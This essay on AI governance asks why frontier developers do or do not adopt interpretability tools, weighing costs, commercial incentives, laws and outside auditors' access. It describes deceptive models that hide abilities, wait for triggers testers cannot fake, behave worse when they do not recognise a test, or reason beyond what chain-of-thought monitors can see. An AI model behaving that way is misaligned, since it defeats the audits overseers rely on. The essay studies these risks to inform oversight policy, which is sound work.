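Outside researchers could do some of this work, but they need access to model internals that developers guard closely. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. Letting outsiders run any analysis without downloading the weights is less risky, but the company still has to set up and monitor that access. Even then, activations and details of the architecture might help a competitor.

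Davies and Bearman accept that developers have legitimate reasons to keep even the written chain of thought private. Competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information. Developers are probably at least as protective of weights and activations. Anthropic requires its outside reviewers to keep information such as a model's architecture, cost and size confidential, but otherwise lets them publish their concerns.

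Secrecy is a much weaker reason for a company not to use the tools itself, because its own staff already have access to its models. OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire shows that a developer can let outsiders analyse its models if it wants to. The main effect of secrecy is probably to slow outside research on the tools.

### Results that are hard to act on

A manager deciding whether to delay a launch needs to know how likely it is that something is wrong. Suppose that 5% of models have a serious hidden fault, and that an interpretability tool flags 60% of the faulty models and 20% of the sound ones. The chance that a flagged model is faulty is

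(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.03 / 0.22 ≈ 14%

so about six out of seven alarms would be false. After the third pointless delay, the manager might well stop asking for the check. If the tool flagged only 2% of sound models, the chance would be

0.03 / (0.03 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.03 / 0.049 ≈ 61%

which is a much better reason to wait. In practice the manager wouldn't know any of these figures, because nobody has a large collection of frontier models known to have hidden faults.

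OpenAI similarly wrote in November 2025 that mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to completely reverse-engineer a model's calculations, had "so far been less immediately useful" than reading the chain of thought. It still considered this a worthwhile long-term bet because a complete explanation would rest on fewer assumptions. A product manager has less reason than a research department to make such a bet, because any benefit may come several models later.

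The difficulty of weighing a vague suspicion against a launch date is the obstacle most likely to shrink as the tools get better. When Claude Opus 4.6 unexpectedly answered in Russian, the cause was mistranslated training data. Anthropic therefore had something specific to repair and didn't have to decide whether a vague suspicion justified a delay.

### Why companies pay the tax anyway

Developers act on concerns other than market share. In 2025, Anthropic ran costly classifiers to guard against weapons misuse, well before it had a cheap probe to replace most of that work. In 2026, it gave up sales by keeping Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability. These decisions count for more than a statement of values, but both concern misuse by people rather than hidden aims in the model.

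In this game, a developer that expected to lose 4 instead of 2 from its own accidents would check its models whether or not its rival did, because the gain from skipping is only 3. Two companies with the same tools and the same market could therefore make different choices because they disagree about the danger. Better evidence about the danger might then increase adoption as much as a cheaper tool would.

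Safety staff can discourage a developer from skipping interpretability work by objecting, refusing to approve a release or leaving for a competitor. Outsiders seldom see such disputes, so this claim rests mostly on reasoning about how companies work. There is some evidence that staff have the means to object. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with a large number of employees, and notes that they can raise concerns if the public version leaves out too much. It also has a process for reporting violations of the policy anonymously.

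OpenAI's recent disclosure that Astra was harder to monitor drew a lot of criticism, including questions from US Senator Chris Van Hollen. Davies and Bearman take the criticism as a sign that a decline in monitorability damages a company's reputation. But they conclude that reputation alone may not be enough to preserve monitorability, because OpenAI released the model anyway.

Concern for its reputation can also discourage a company from testing its models. The criticism of OpenAI came after it tested Astra's monitorability and published an unfavourable result. A developer that had never run the test would have had no result to publish, and might have received less attention. Davies and Bearman recommend that all leading developers report the same indicators, which would make it harder to avoid criticism by not testing.

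## Commercial and engineering reasons to adopt

Competition discourages developers from safety work that takes time and money without improving their products, but it encourages work that makes a model better or cheaper. If interpretability helped engineers build better products, companies would adopt it for the same reason they buy faster chips. Some researchers have hoped for this since at least 2019.

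### Olah's plan to make understanding normal

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes how Olah thought machine learning research might change. Researchers mostly made progress by trial and error, trying many techniques on a benchmark and keeping whatever raised the score. Olah wanted them to practise "deliberate design" instead, working out why a model succeeds or fails and using that knowledge to build the next one. Under this approach, a large part of the field would only study existing models, for example by cataloguing the circuits that appear in many networks.

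He also expected a less direct benefit. In 2019 it was completely normal for developers to know nothing about how their models worked inside, but if they came to understand part of a model, they might start to worry about the rest. Similarly, someone who has only seen people build bridges by piling up wood may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger bridge. Once they have watched an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, a bridge without such an analysis looks alarming.

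Something like this has happened with the chain of thought. Once OpenAI could measure how monitorable it was, outsiders criticised the company for the decline in GPT-6 Astra. There is less sign of this with models' internals. Anthropic has published white-box audits since 2025, but rivals don't seem to have drawn similar criticism for leaving them out of their system cards.

To change the field, Olah wanted to win over existing researchers and recruit new ones. He thought interpretability would suit people without much compute, who could still contribute even when only a few companies could train the largest models. It also offered plenty of easy discoveries. But employers hired and promoted researchers for conference papers that beat a benchmark, so he founded Distill, an online journal meant to give this kind of work academic credit. Distill published visualisations and clear explanations,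 supported interactive diagrams, and looked enough like an ordinary journal for other researchers to take it seriously. Olah suggested recruiting neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already study brain circuits and protein interactions and would find experiments on artificial networks much easier to run.

Distill didn't last. In 2021 its volunteer editors, some of them burnt out, announced a one-year break that they said might become indefinite. They were no longer sure that running a journal was better than encouraging authors to self-publish. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread has kept much of Distill's style, but publishing on a company's own website can't do much for a university researcher's career.

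Olah's plan has produced more people who study models, but it hasn't done much to change how everyone else builds them. Several large AI companies now have interpretability teams, but the field is still small. In July 2025 Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, guessed that fewer than 150 people in the world worked on interpretability full time. Orgad and colleagues noted that scientists outside the field seldom credit it with changing how they train models.

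### Safety methods that pay for themselves

The 2024 essay *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* contrasts alignment taxes with "alignment windfalls", safety methods that also improve the developer's product. It argues that because the rewards for leading in AI are so large, companies will treat alignment taxes as inefficiencies to remove and will find windfalls very appealing. People who want safer AI should therefore look for windfalls, and regulation can help by making unsafe approaches more expensive.

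Suppose that in the game with two developers, the check also improves the product by an amount *b*. Skipping it then pays only if

*s* + *c* > *a* + *p* + *b*

With the earlier values of 2, 1, 2 and 0, checking is the better choice whenever the windfall *b* is above 1. A penalty above 1 would have the same effect, but it would require a regulator.

Interpretability has produced few clear commercial gains so far. Probes cut the extra computing needed for Anthropic's weapons safeguards from about 24% to roughly 1%, but the product would still be slightly cheaper to run without these safeguards. Goodfire's work on Gemma comes closer to a clear gain, because customers want a model that makes up fewer facts, and using probes as rewards was far cheaper than having a large model check every claim. Finding the cause of Claude Opus 4.6's unexpected answers in Russian was also good for the product.

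Using OpenAI's sparse models would clearly put a developer at a disadvantage, since they need at least 100 times as much compute as comparable dense models. Anthropic's experiments on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised when it was being tested also didn't make the model more attractive to customers, and may have made it look worse.

Interpretability tools seem to pay for themselves when they deal with faults that customers notice. Customers soon complain about answers in the wrong language, for example. But a model that misbehaves only when it is unlikely to be caught could satisfy customers for a long time, so developers have less commercial reason to pay for tools that look for hidden aims.

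*Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* is more optimistic. It compares safety research to solar power, which cost $100 per watt in the 1970s and now costs less than $0.30. It also cites ten papers as examples of safety methods that improve performance. Most are about training models on feedback, or having models criticise and correct answers, and don't involve looking at a model's internals. The title of one, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, suggests that training with human feedback can reduce performance.

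*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that the best outcome would be a system that is capable partly because of its safety properties. One commenter objected that people usually reserve the term "alignment tax" for methods that don't improve capabilities cost-effectively. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it affects where safety researchers should put their effort. Companies will probably adopt a method that pays for itself whether or not anyone calls it a safety method, so persuasion and regulation matter more for methods that don't pay for themselves.

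### Amodei's case for a competitive advantage

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei described a market for models whose decisions can be explained. Companies avoid using AI in many high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings because they can't set firm limits on its mistakes. In some cases, such as mortgage assessments, the law rules out opaque models because lenders must be able to explain their decisions.

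Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to apply interpretability commercially, especially in industries where customers will pay more for explanations. He encouraged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability, and told competitors that if they didn't want Anthropic to have this advantage, they "too should invest more". The threat of losing customers may move a company that ignores appeals to safety.

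The threat only works if the tools can produce explanations that customers can use, which is hard. A lender, for example, needs the actual reasons it turned down a particular applicant. The label on an SAE feature describes the texts that tend to activate it, which may not be why the model reached this decision, and natural language autoencoders sometimes invent details. The lender could instead use a decision tree with a handful of variables, which is easy to explain. A language model would have to judge applicants better than the tree and also come with an explanation that a court would accept. Since then, Anthropic has mostly described using interpretability for safeguards, audits and debugging of its own models, not for explanations sold to lenders.

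The essay also set a goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This was more ambitious than Amodei's own forecast. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability could reliably diagnose even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. His evidence included an exercise in which Anthropic had one team plant a fault in a model and other teams look for it. Several found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. He also admitted that much work remained. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If so, the company had found at most about 3% of the concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet.

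With 2027 only weeks away, Anthropic doesn't look close to its goal. In its auditing benchmark, agents with a natural language autoencoder but no access to the training data found the planted cause only 12–15% of the time. In October, Anthropic also retired its much easier roadmap goal for 2026, that interpretability should add something meaningful to behavioural tests. However, its system cards now routinely include interpretability results, and it has another twelve months if "by 2027" means the end of that year.

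### What large companies say about opaque models

If opacity loses AI developers many sales, their customers would probably mention it. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied 539 public documents from 200 listed companies, made up of the world's 100 largest and a random 100 from the next 900. The documents included an annual report from each company. A language model classified passages that might acknowledge any of 24 AI risks, and people checked the results.

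Of the 100 largest companies, 19 acknowledged that AI systems can be hard to understand or explain. This made it the sixth most common risk, well behind discrimination, which 41 companies mentioned, but well ahead of misalignment, which only 2 did. For the 1,000 largest companies, the researchers estimate the share at 7.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3% to 11.3%. To get this figure, they counted each of the top 100 once and each company in the random sample nine times, which works out as

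(19 + 6 × 9) / 1,000 = 7.3%

so only six of the companies outside the top 100 had mentioned the problem.

Saeri and colleagues point out that disclosure is an imperfect guide to what companies think. A company may care about explanations without saying so, or mention them in an annual report to look responsible. Still, these figures don't suggest that many buyers are pressing developers for interpretable models. The researchers also cite US Census Bureau figures showing that AI use among American companies with at least 250 employees rose from 33% to 42% between January and August 2026. Opacity may keep AI out of some jobs, but many large companies use it anyway.

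### Who buys interpretability

Another indication of demand comes from Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and research. Several of its early partners were in science, including the Mayo Clinic, the materials company Radical AI and the Arc Institute, which built the DNA model Evo 2. According to SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025), Arc's co-founder Patrick Hsu said Goodfire's tools had helped the institute extract "novel biological concepts" from Evo 2.

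These customers want to find out what a model has learned about biology or materials. This is close to the last of Olah's four benefits, an AI that people use by looking inside it. Olah thought such "microscopes" were unlikely to compete with AI systems that act on their own, but a research institute that only wants a new idea about genes doesn't need them to. Ho adds that scientific models are good for testing interpretability tools, because researchers can compare what they find with the physical world. Money from science could therefore improve tools that AI developers later use. However, some of the enthusiasm comes from interested parties such as the Mayo Clinic, which Goodfire notes has a financial interest in the technology they are working on together.

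Goodfire's project with Ai2, a developer of fully open models, was closer to what a leading developer would need. Goodfire predicted how training would change a model's behaviour before the full run. It traced a decline in safety to individual training examples, then tested changes meant to reverse the decline without losing improvements elsewhere. Goodfire has also released Silico, a tool that lets engineers look inside a model and adjust it during training, according to a PulseAugur summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage.

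However, Goodfire's own researchers are cautious about selling the largest developers the product with the most obvious engineering value. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, they agreed that techniques for shaping a model through its internals are immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet.

Investors are betting that demand will grow. Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025, less than a year after its founding, and PR Newswire's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation to Design Models* announced a larger round in 2026. Anthropic joined the first round, and Amodei called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable. But Anthropic reportedly put in only $1 million, or 2% of the round, which is more a friendly gesture than evidence of what the tools are worth to a developer.

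### OpenAI's talks with Goodfire

The best evidence that a leading developer might pay a lot for interpretability comes from OpenAI. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times during the summer, while OpenAI staff were scrambling to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* adds that Altman was especially interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire.

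According to ITHome's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese account of the same reporting, a senior OpenAI executive suggested either buying Goodfire for over $5 billion or making some other commercial arrangement. That price was more than four times Goodfire's February valuation. The companies never agreed on a sale because Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold to several developers. The offer, the price and Goodfire's reasons all come from unnamed sources.

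OpenAI and Goodfire have both announced the smaller arrangement they did reach, in which Goodfire's researchers work inside OpenAI. ITHome reports that the researchers will have access to internal signals from training runs and will look for known risks and unexpected behaviour that ordinary monitoring may miss. OpenAI presents this as one of its independent assessments, but the findings are mainly for its own researchers. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it looks a lot like contract work. That is a fair criticism if the aim is independent scrutiny, but contract work is encouraging as evidence of adoption because it suggests that OpenAI expects the tools to help its engineers.

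The timing suggests that OpenAI's interest in interpretability grew when it needed to explain something that had gone wrong, which is a different motive from wanting to sell explainable models. If other developers are similar, a serious incident may increase adoption more than years of argument about the benefits.

Goodfire's independence also affects whether every leading developer adopts these tools. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, OpenAI would have had little reason to supply the tools to Anthropic or Google. As an independent company, Goodfire earns more by selling to all of them.

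### Whether better tools would speed up capabilities

The main objection to relying on developers' self-interest is that tools which help engineers improve models may also bring dangerous capabilities sooner. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, a 2023 forum post, explains that basic discoveries about how networks work often suggest ways to make them more capable. It finds no general answer to its title question because the balance of benefit and risk varies between pieces of work.

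*If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* supports interpretability research but argues that it involves a trade-off and that some findings may be better kept private. It suggests that researchers could share such findings within a network of people who promise not to use them to advance the frontier. But a developer outside the network can't adopt a safety tool it doesn't know about. A commenter on the post doubted that interpretability needed a special rule, because researchers who strongly suspect that a result will advance capabilities have a reason to hold it back whatever field it comes from.

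Part of this debate began with H3, a 2022 language model design that drew on interpretability research into how models find and copy earlier parts of a text. Some people in AI safety worried that this research had contributed to a more capable design. In the discussion of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, one commenter thought H3 should change few people's minds, because clever additions to a network's structure nearly always perform worse than simpler designs with more compute. The participants could name only a few exceptions.

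*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* has a stronger example, the study of "attention sinks". When a language model processes a token, a mechanism called attention gives each earlier token a score, *s*, for how relevant it is. The model then turns the scores into weights:

weight of token *i* = e^(*sᵢ*) / (the sum of e^(*s*) over all the tokens)

The weights always add up to 1, so the model has to put its attention somewhere even if nothing is relevant. Models often learn to put it on a token that does little harm, such as the first one in the text, which then acts as a sink. Once engineers know this, they can change the design. One option is to add 1 to the bottom of the fraction, so that the weights no longer have to add up to 1. If there are three irrelevant tokens, each with a score of −3, the ordinary formula gives each of them a weight of 0.33. With the change, each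 gets

0.05 / (1 + 0.15) ≈ 0.04

and the model can ignore all three.

According to the essay, research on attention sinks and related oddities has led to "numerous fundamental improvements". The essay counts informal analysis by engineers as interpretability, which seems reasonable, and urges researchers to look for methods that lead clearly from analysis to improvement. But an engineer can fix attention sinks without learning anything about whether the model would deceive its users. The critics fear that companies will adopt only the profitable part of interpretability.

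Olah agreed that his work probably sped up capabilities, but bet that the benefits would outweigh this. He thought the outcome depended on whether people who understand their models can design better ones than an automated search that tries many designs. If they can, capabilities will advance faster, but the field will also move to deliberate design, which he expected to help alignment a lot. If they can't, the field will get neither the acceleration nor this benefit, but can still use interpretability for audits.

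The weak point in his argument is the assumption that the harm and the benefit occur together. A company can apply one insight about attention and still build everything else by trial and error. Automated search has also become more capable since 2019. Google's AlphaEvolve found a probe design about as good as the one the company's researchers had developed, without needing a theory of why the design worked.

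Whether acceleration does more harm than good depends on how much interpretability speeds up each side, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that dangerous capabilities are 8 years away and adequate safety methods are 10 years away, which leaves a dangerous gap of 2 years. If interpretability makes safety research 30% faster and capabilities research 10% faster, the gap becomes

10 / 1.3 − 8 / 1.1 ≈ 0.4 years

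so the world is better off, although the danger arrives sooner. If companies adopt only the profitable part, safety research might be just 5% faster:

10 / 1.05 − 8 / 1.1 ≈ 2.3 years

and the gap is longer than it would have been without interpretability.

No leading developer appears to have published a measurement of how much interpretability has improved a frontier model's abilities. Anthropic's repair of the language bug shows that the tools can help engineers working on a frontier model, but it fixed a fault and did not make the model more capable. Goodfire's measured results come from a small open model. So far there is little sign that interpretability has sped up capabilities much, which also leaves the engineering case for adopting it fairly weak.

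The risk also varies between tools. Basic research on how networks calculate could help anyone design a stronger model, whereas a probe that detects requests for weapons can't do much to make a model more capable. But the probe may let a company sell a model it would otherwise have held back.

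## Commitments, laws and outside auditors

Few customers will pay extra for a tool that looks for hidden aims in a model, so self-interest alone may not lead a developer to use one. In the game with two developers, a penalty above 1 made checking the better choice if someone always noticed a skipped check. If an auditor noticed only a quarter of the time, the penalty would have to be above 4. A rule's effect therefore depends partly on how well its enforcers can detect violations.

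### Hubinger's proposal

Hubinger's *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023) responded to a growing interest in standards and tests for advanced AI. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, for instance, included a test of whether the model could replicate on its own. Hubinger liked such tests as a measure of what a model can do, but he didn't trust them to show whether it is deceptive. He returned to this distinction a few months later in *When can we trust model evaluations?*

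A reader of the first essay explained the distinction in terms of training. If a model hides an ability and the developer trains it on a task that needs that ability, it scores badly, and training pushes it to do better. A deceptive model that acts aligned already scores well, so training doesn't discourage the pretence.

Hubinger worried that society would settle on a test in which an outside auditor checks only a finished model's behaviour, without seeing its internals or earlier snapshots from training. If models that passed were considered safe, he thought it could become "essentially impossible" to get developers to put real effort into preventing deception.

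He proposed testing the developer instead, by requiring it to show that it understands what sort of model it has and why training produced that model. The requirement would become stricter as models became more capable, and behavioural tests would continue alongside it. He thought people would accept this more readily than many other safety standards, because most industries don't normally sell powerful systems that nobody understands.

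The standard couldn't prescribe a method, partly because the best techniques might change, and Hubinger stressed that he wasn't asking for a standard based on mechanistic interpretability. It also had to require enough understanding to catch dangerous failures. That condition was harder to meet because he wasn't sure anyone had ever understood a model that well.

### How could a developer prove that it understands a model?

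Hubinger considered three existing techniques and found problems with all of them. The first was causal scrubbing, in which a researcher claims that certain parts of a model produce some behaviour, then replaces the activations in the other parts with activations from different inputs. If the behaviour stays the same, the claim passes the test. But the claim that every part matters also passes, because it leaves nothing to replace.

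A commenter from Redwood Research said that the organisation was experimenting with a penalty for large explanations. A simplified version would be

score = share of the behaviour preserved − 0.5 × share of the model used

The trivial explanation, that the whole model matters, would then score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. An explanation that picks out 2% of the model and preserves 90% of the behaviour would score 0.9 − 0.01 = 0.89. Redwood also wanted explanations to survive an adversary, who would try to change the model's predictions by restoring parts that the explanation called unimportant. These measures help with the trivial explanation, but they still commit everyone to one form of understanding, which Hubinger wanted to avoid.

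Auditing games, in which one team plants a fault and another looks for it, show how well a tool can tell models apart, but not how well a developer understands the model it is about to release.

The remaining option was to ask developers to predict how their model would behave in new situations. A developer could do this without understanding the model, for example by training a similar one and watching what it does. Nobody can test the most important prediction either, because a deceptive model might wait for a signal that testers can't fake, such as the factors of a number too large for any existing computer to factor.

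In the comments, Hubinger suggested another test, in which the developer has to correct a fault only by removing training data. Adding examples of good behaviour can cover up a fault, but removing the right data requires some idea of what the model learned from it. He admitted that retraining a frontier model would be too expensive and hoped somebody would find an approximation. Goodfire's work with Ai2 in 2026 came fairly close, tracing a decline in safety to individual training examples. That work benefited from a fully open model, and no outsider has the same access to Claude or GPT-6 Astra.

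Hubinger also suggested a more modest rule requiring developers to explain each failure after it happens. This might be enough if AI advanced slowly, although some later failure could be too serious to recover from. Anthropic could have followed this rule for the model that answered English questions in Russian. OpenAI would have found it much harder after the Hugging Face break-in, because its researchers could no longer query the main model involved. So even this rule would require companies to keep the models and records that an investigation needs.

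Some commenters doubted that a general standard was possible. One pointed out that scientists can refute a theory but never prove it, so a developer can't prove that it understands a model. Another cited the idea that a theory can have at most two of generality, precision and realism. These objections rule out certainty, but engineers in other fields also work without it. Hubinger himself raised the more serious difficulty that nobody knew which test would distinguish a developer that understands its model from one that only sounds as if it does.

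### Promises and the White House accord

In September 2026, Amodei pledged to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic, and Altman soon promised the same at OpenAI, with "employee-like access". At the end of the month, leaders of several large AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the accord encouraged companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", but nobody had settled how to pay these evaluators, what they would see or whom they would report to.

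The quoted wording doesn't mention model internals, so an auditor could satisfy it by only reading documents and interviewing staff. The accord may still have had some effect, since ITPro reports that OpenAI named it as one reason for the outside assessments the company announced in November.

Mowshowitz finds it discouraging that OpenAI cited the accord as its reason rather than Altman's much stronger pledge, since the company may be retreating from that pledge. He also points out that none of the planned assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. When a company promises assessments voluntarily, it can decide what they cover.

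### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for its frontier training runs. The November agreement with Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, gives an idea of the claims such an argument might contain. As Mowshowitz quotes the agreement, Apollo will assess whether:

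- training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions
- strong tests and attempts at provocation don't bring out subversion
- the models haven't attempted subversion during internal use
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion

None of these claims mentions interpretability, but a developer would probably need it to fully support the second or the fourth. A model may behave well under provocation because it recognises that it is being tested, and a monitor that reads only the chain of thought misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down.

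A demanding reviewer could therefore create pressure for interpretability without prescribing it, much as Hubinger wanted, but an undemanding one could accept a good behavioural score alone. The developer writes the argument and picks the evidence. In Anthropic's report on the risks of misaligned models, interpretability was only "exploratory" evidence.

METR, an outside reviewer, has some experience with arguments of this kind from reviewing several of Anthropic's risk reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed, among other things, whether Anthropic's February 2026 report gave enough information to support its claims. The report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a survey of how staff used the models, so readers of the public version have to trust Anthropic and METR. METR had seen some of this evidence through other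 work with Anthropic, but it didn't judge whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer assesses catastrophic risks and uses outside assessors, but the developer chooses its own methods. New York's RAISE Act takes a broadly similar approach. These laws can turn a voluntary promise into a duty, so a developer that put white-box audits in its framework would have to carry them out or publicly change the framework. A developer that never mentions such audits has no such duty, which could make companies more careful about what they promise.

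Illinois SB 315 adds annual audits. An auditor who visits every year is more likely to notice a skipped check than an official who reads a published document. But if the auditor checks only whether the company follows its own framework, the audit will cover interpretability only where the framework does. A yearly audit may also miss a model that the company trains and releases between visits.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the code asks for "appropriate" access for evaluators but doesn't specify what this means in practice. An auditor could argue that it includes access to the model's activations, while a developer could argue that letting evaluators question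 the model is enough.

Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu write in *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) that industry has responded to the AI Act mostly by training models to give better answers, without examining how the models work internally. Companies will probably choose the cheapest way to comply, which for most of them will not be interpretability.

Governments can also act after something goes wrong. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI and, as ITPro reports, described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". A developer that fears such a lawsuit has a reason to look for faults before they cause harm, but it may also worry about keeping records that a court could read.

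### Public money

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends that the defence research agency DARPA lead a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, and that the government prioritise these subjects in its next research plan. But the plan doesn't oblige developers to use anything the programme produces.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* proposes that the government pay for research through grants, prizes and tax credits, or promise to buy a tool if somebody builds it. It also proposes agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups, under which government experts would look for model weaknesses that matter to national security and researchers would use interpretability to fix them.

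The memo's remaining proposal, which might influence developers more directly, is that federal agencies buying AI for high-stakes work should prefer systems that people can understand, for instance by counting opacity as a cost. If an opaque system costs $10 million and a more interpretable one costs $11 million, an agency that adds $2 million to the opaque system's price would buy the interpretable one. However, someone would have to justify the $2 million, and the memo acknowledges that this requires ranking developers' interpretability efforts, which is currently hard to do, and that standard measures might be premature.

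Funding is most justified for tools that many developers could use but none has much reason to pay for. It mostly affects the first step from tools to safety, the quality of the tools themselves, because developers still decide whether to use them.

| Lever | What it asks for | Who checks | Place of interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledges and White House accord | Outside evaluators or auditors | Evaluators the company selects | Depends on the access they negotiate |
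| Safety cases | An argument that a model or training run is safe enough | The company, and any reviewers it admits | One possible kind of evidence |
| California and New York laws | A published safety framework | State officials | Only what the developer includes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits | Auditors | Depends on what the audit covers |
| EU code of practice | "Appropriate" access for evaluators | The EU's AI Office | Depends on the meaning of "appropriate" |
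| AI Action Plan and related proposals | Research funding and purchasing preferences | Government agencies | Named directly |

The lever that names interpretability most clearly thus places the fewest duties on developers.

### What an auditor needs to see

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that an auditor who can only query a model will miss too much. In its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model behaved worse when auditors suppressed its recognition that it was being tested. An outsider with only query access couldn't have discovered this, and could have run the honeypot tests, recorded no misaligned actions and written a favourable report.

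| Step in an audit | Access it needs |
|---|---|
| Count misaligned actions on test prompts | Questions and answers |
| Exaggerate the difference between two versions of a model | Output scores from both versions |
| Find which features became more active during training | Activations from both versions |
| Suppress the model's recognition of a test | Permission to change activations while the model writes |
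| Trace a habit to its source | Training data and records |

Auditors may also need to train the model themselves, since a little fine-tuning can reveal an ability that ordinary questions don't. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an early statement that ARC, METR's predecessor, would itself need to fine-tune GPT-4 and test the version OpenAI released before anyone could reliably judge the model's risky abilities. METR wanted to correct the impression that it officially oversaw the large developers. It had run some informal trials but had no formal commitments on access.

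Developers fear that such access would let somebody steal the model. In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) describe a way to reduce this risk. Researchers using their system, the National Deep Inference Fabric, send code to the secure computers where the model runs. The code can read and change the model's activations, while the developer keeps the weights, monitors what researchers do and limits how much they can download.

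Limiting how much auditors can download can be quite effective at protecting a model's weights. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up 2,000 gigabytes, so an auditor limited to one gigabyte a day would need about five and a half years to copy it, even if nobody noticed. Activations and architectural details could still leak, so the limit protects a company's ideas less well.

Bau and colleagues also argue that secrecy had reduced the United States' influence over the field. Early research on how reasoning models work focused on the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, because OpenAI gave outsiders no access to the internals of its own models. They recommend public funding, computing power for researchers and a standards group at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They have an interest in the outcome, since Bau directs the Fabric. Two of his co-authors helped found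 Goodfire and Transluce, which later became assessors of OpenAI.

A less intrusive option is to have outsiders check the developer's own audit. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "confirmation" and distinguishes it from assessments in which outsiders apply their own methods. For a white-box audit, a reviewer could ask how many features the researchers tried before they found one that supported their explanation, or how they knew that steering hadn't simply made the model worse at reasoning. This kind of review requires expertise and honest records more than direct access to the weights.

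### The access auditors have had

In 2025, outside testers mostly got models to test and documents to read. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside testers early snapshots of its o3 model as well as the versions it was considering for launch. For METR's October 2025 review of a pilot risk report, Anthropic shared internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. This was unusually open, but much of it was what Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access, which means information about a model rather than access to the model itself.

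Charnock and colleagues still found in January 2026 that evaluators often had limited access and information and too little time. Three months later, the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of attacking its safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute couldn't properly test the final version, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. OpenAI also had no obligation to act on the institute's findings.

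Evaluators sometimes hold back to keep their access. In early 2026, METR ran an exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it gave the companies a "silent exit option" and set a relatively high bar for contesting their redactions. METR explained that its work depends on good relations with them. It deserves credit for admitting this, but an auditor with a legal right of access would have less reason to make such concessions.

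Outside evaluators' access to Anthropic improved considerably in October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Other evaluators get less access, and those on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need approval to publish.

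The exceptions understandably include customer data and legally privileged material, but they also include the model's architecture. An auditor needs some architectural details to interpret activations and to calculate how long a model can reason without writing anything down. If Anthropic moved to an architecture that was harder to monitor, METR might have to infer the change from the model's behaviour.

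OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Their terms differ a lot:

- Apollo has a team of six for four months. It gets selected models, snapshots and training data, and will publish two reports.
- METR examines misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a second assessment still under negotiation.
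- Transluce reviews the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire reads models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

So the only agreement that centres on interpretability is also the one least intended to inform the public.

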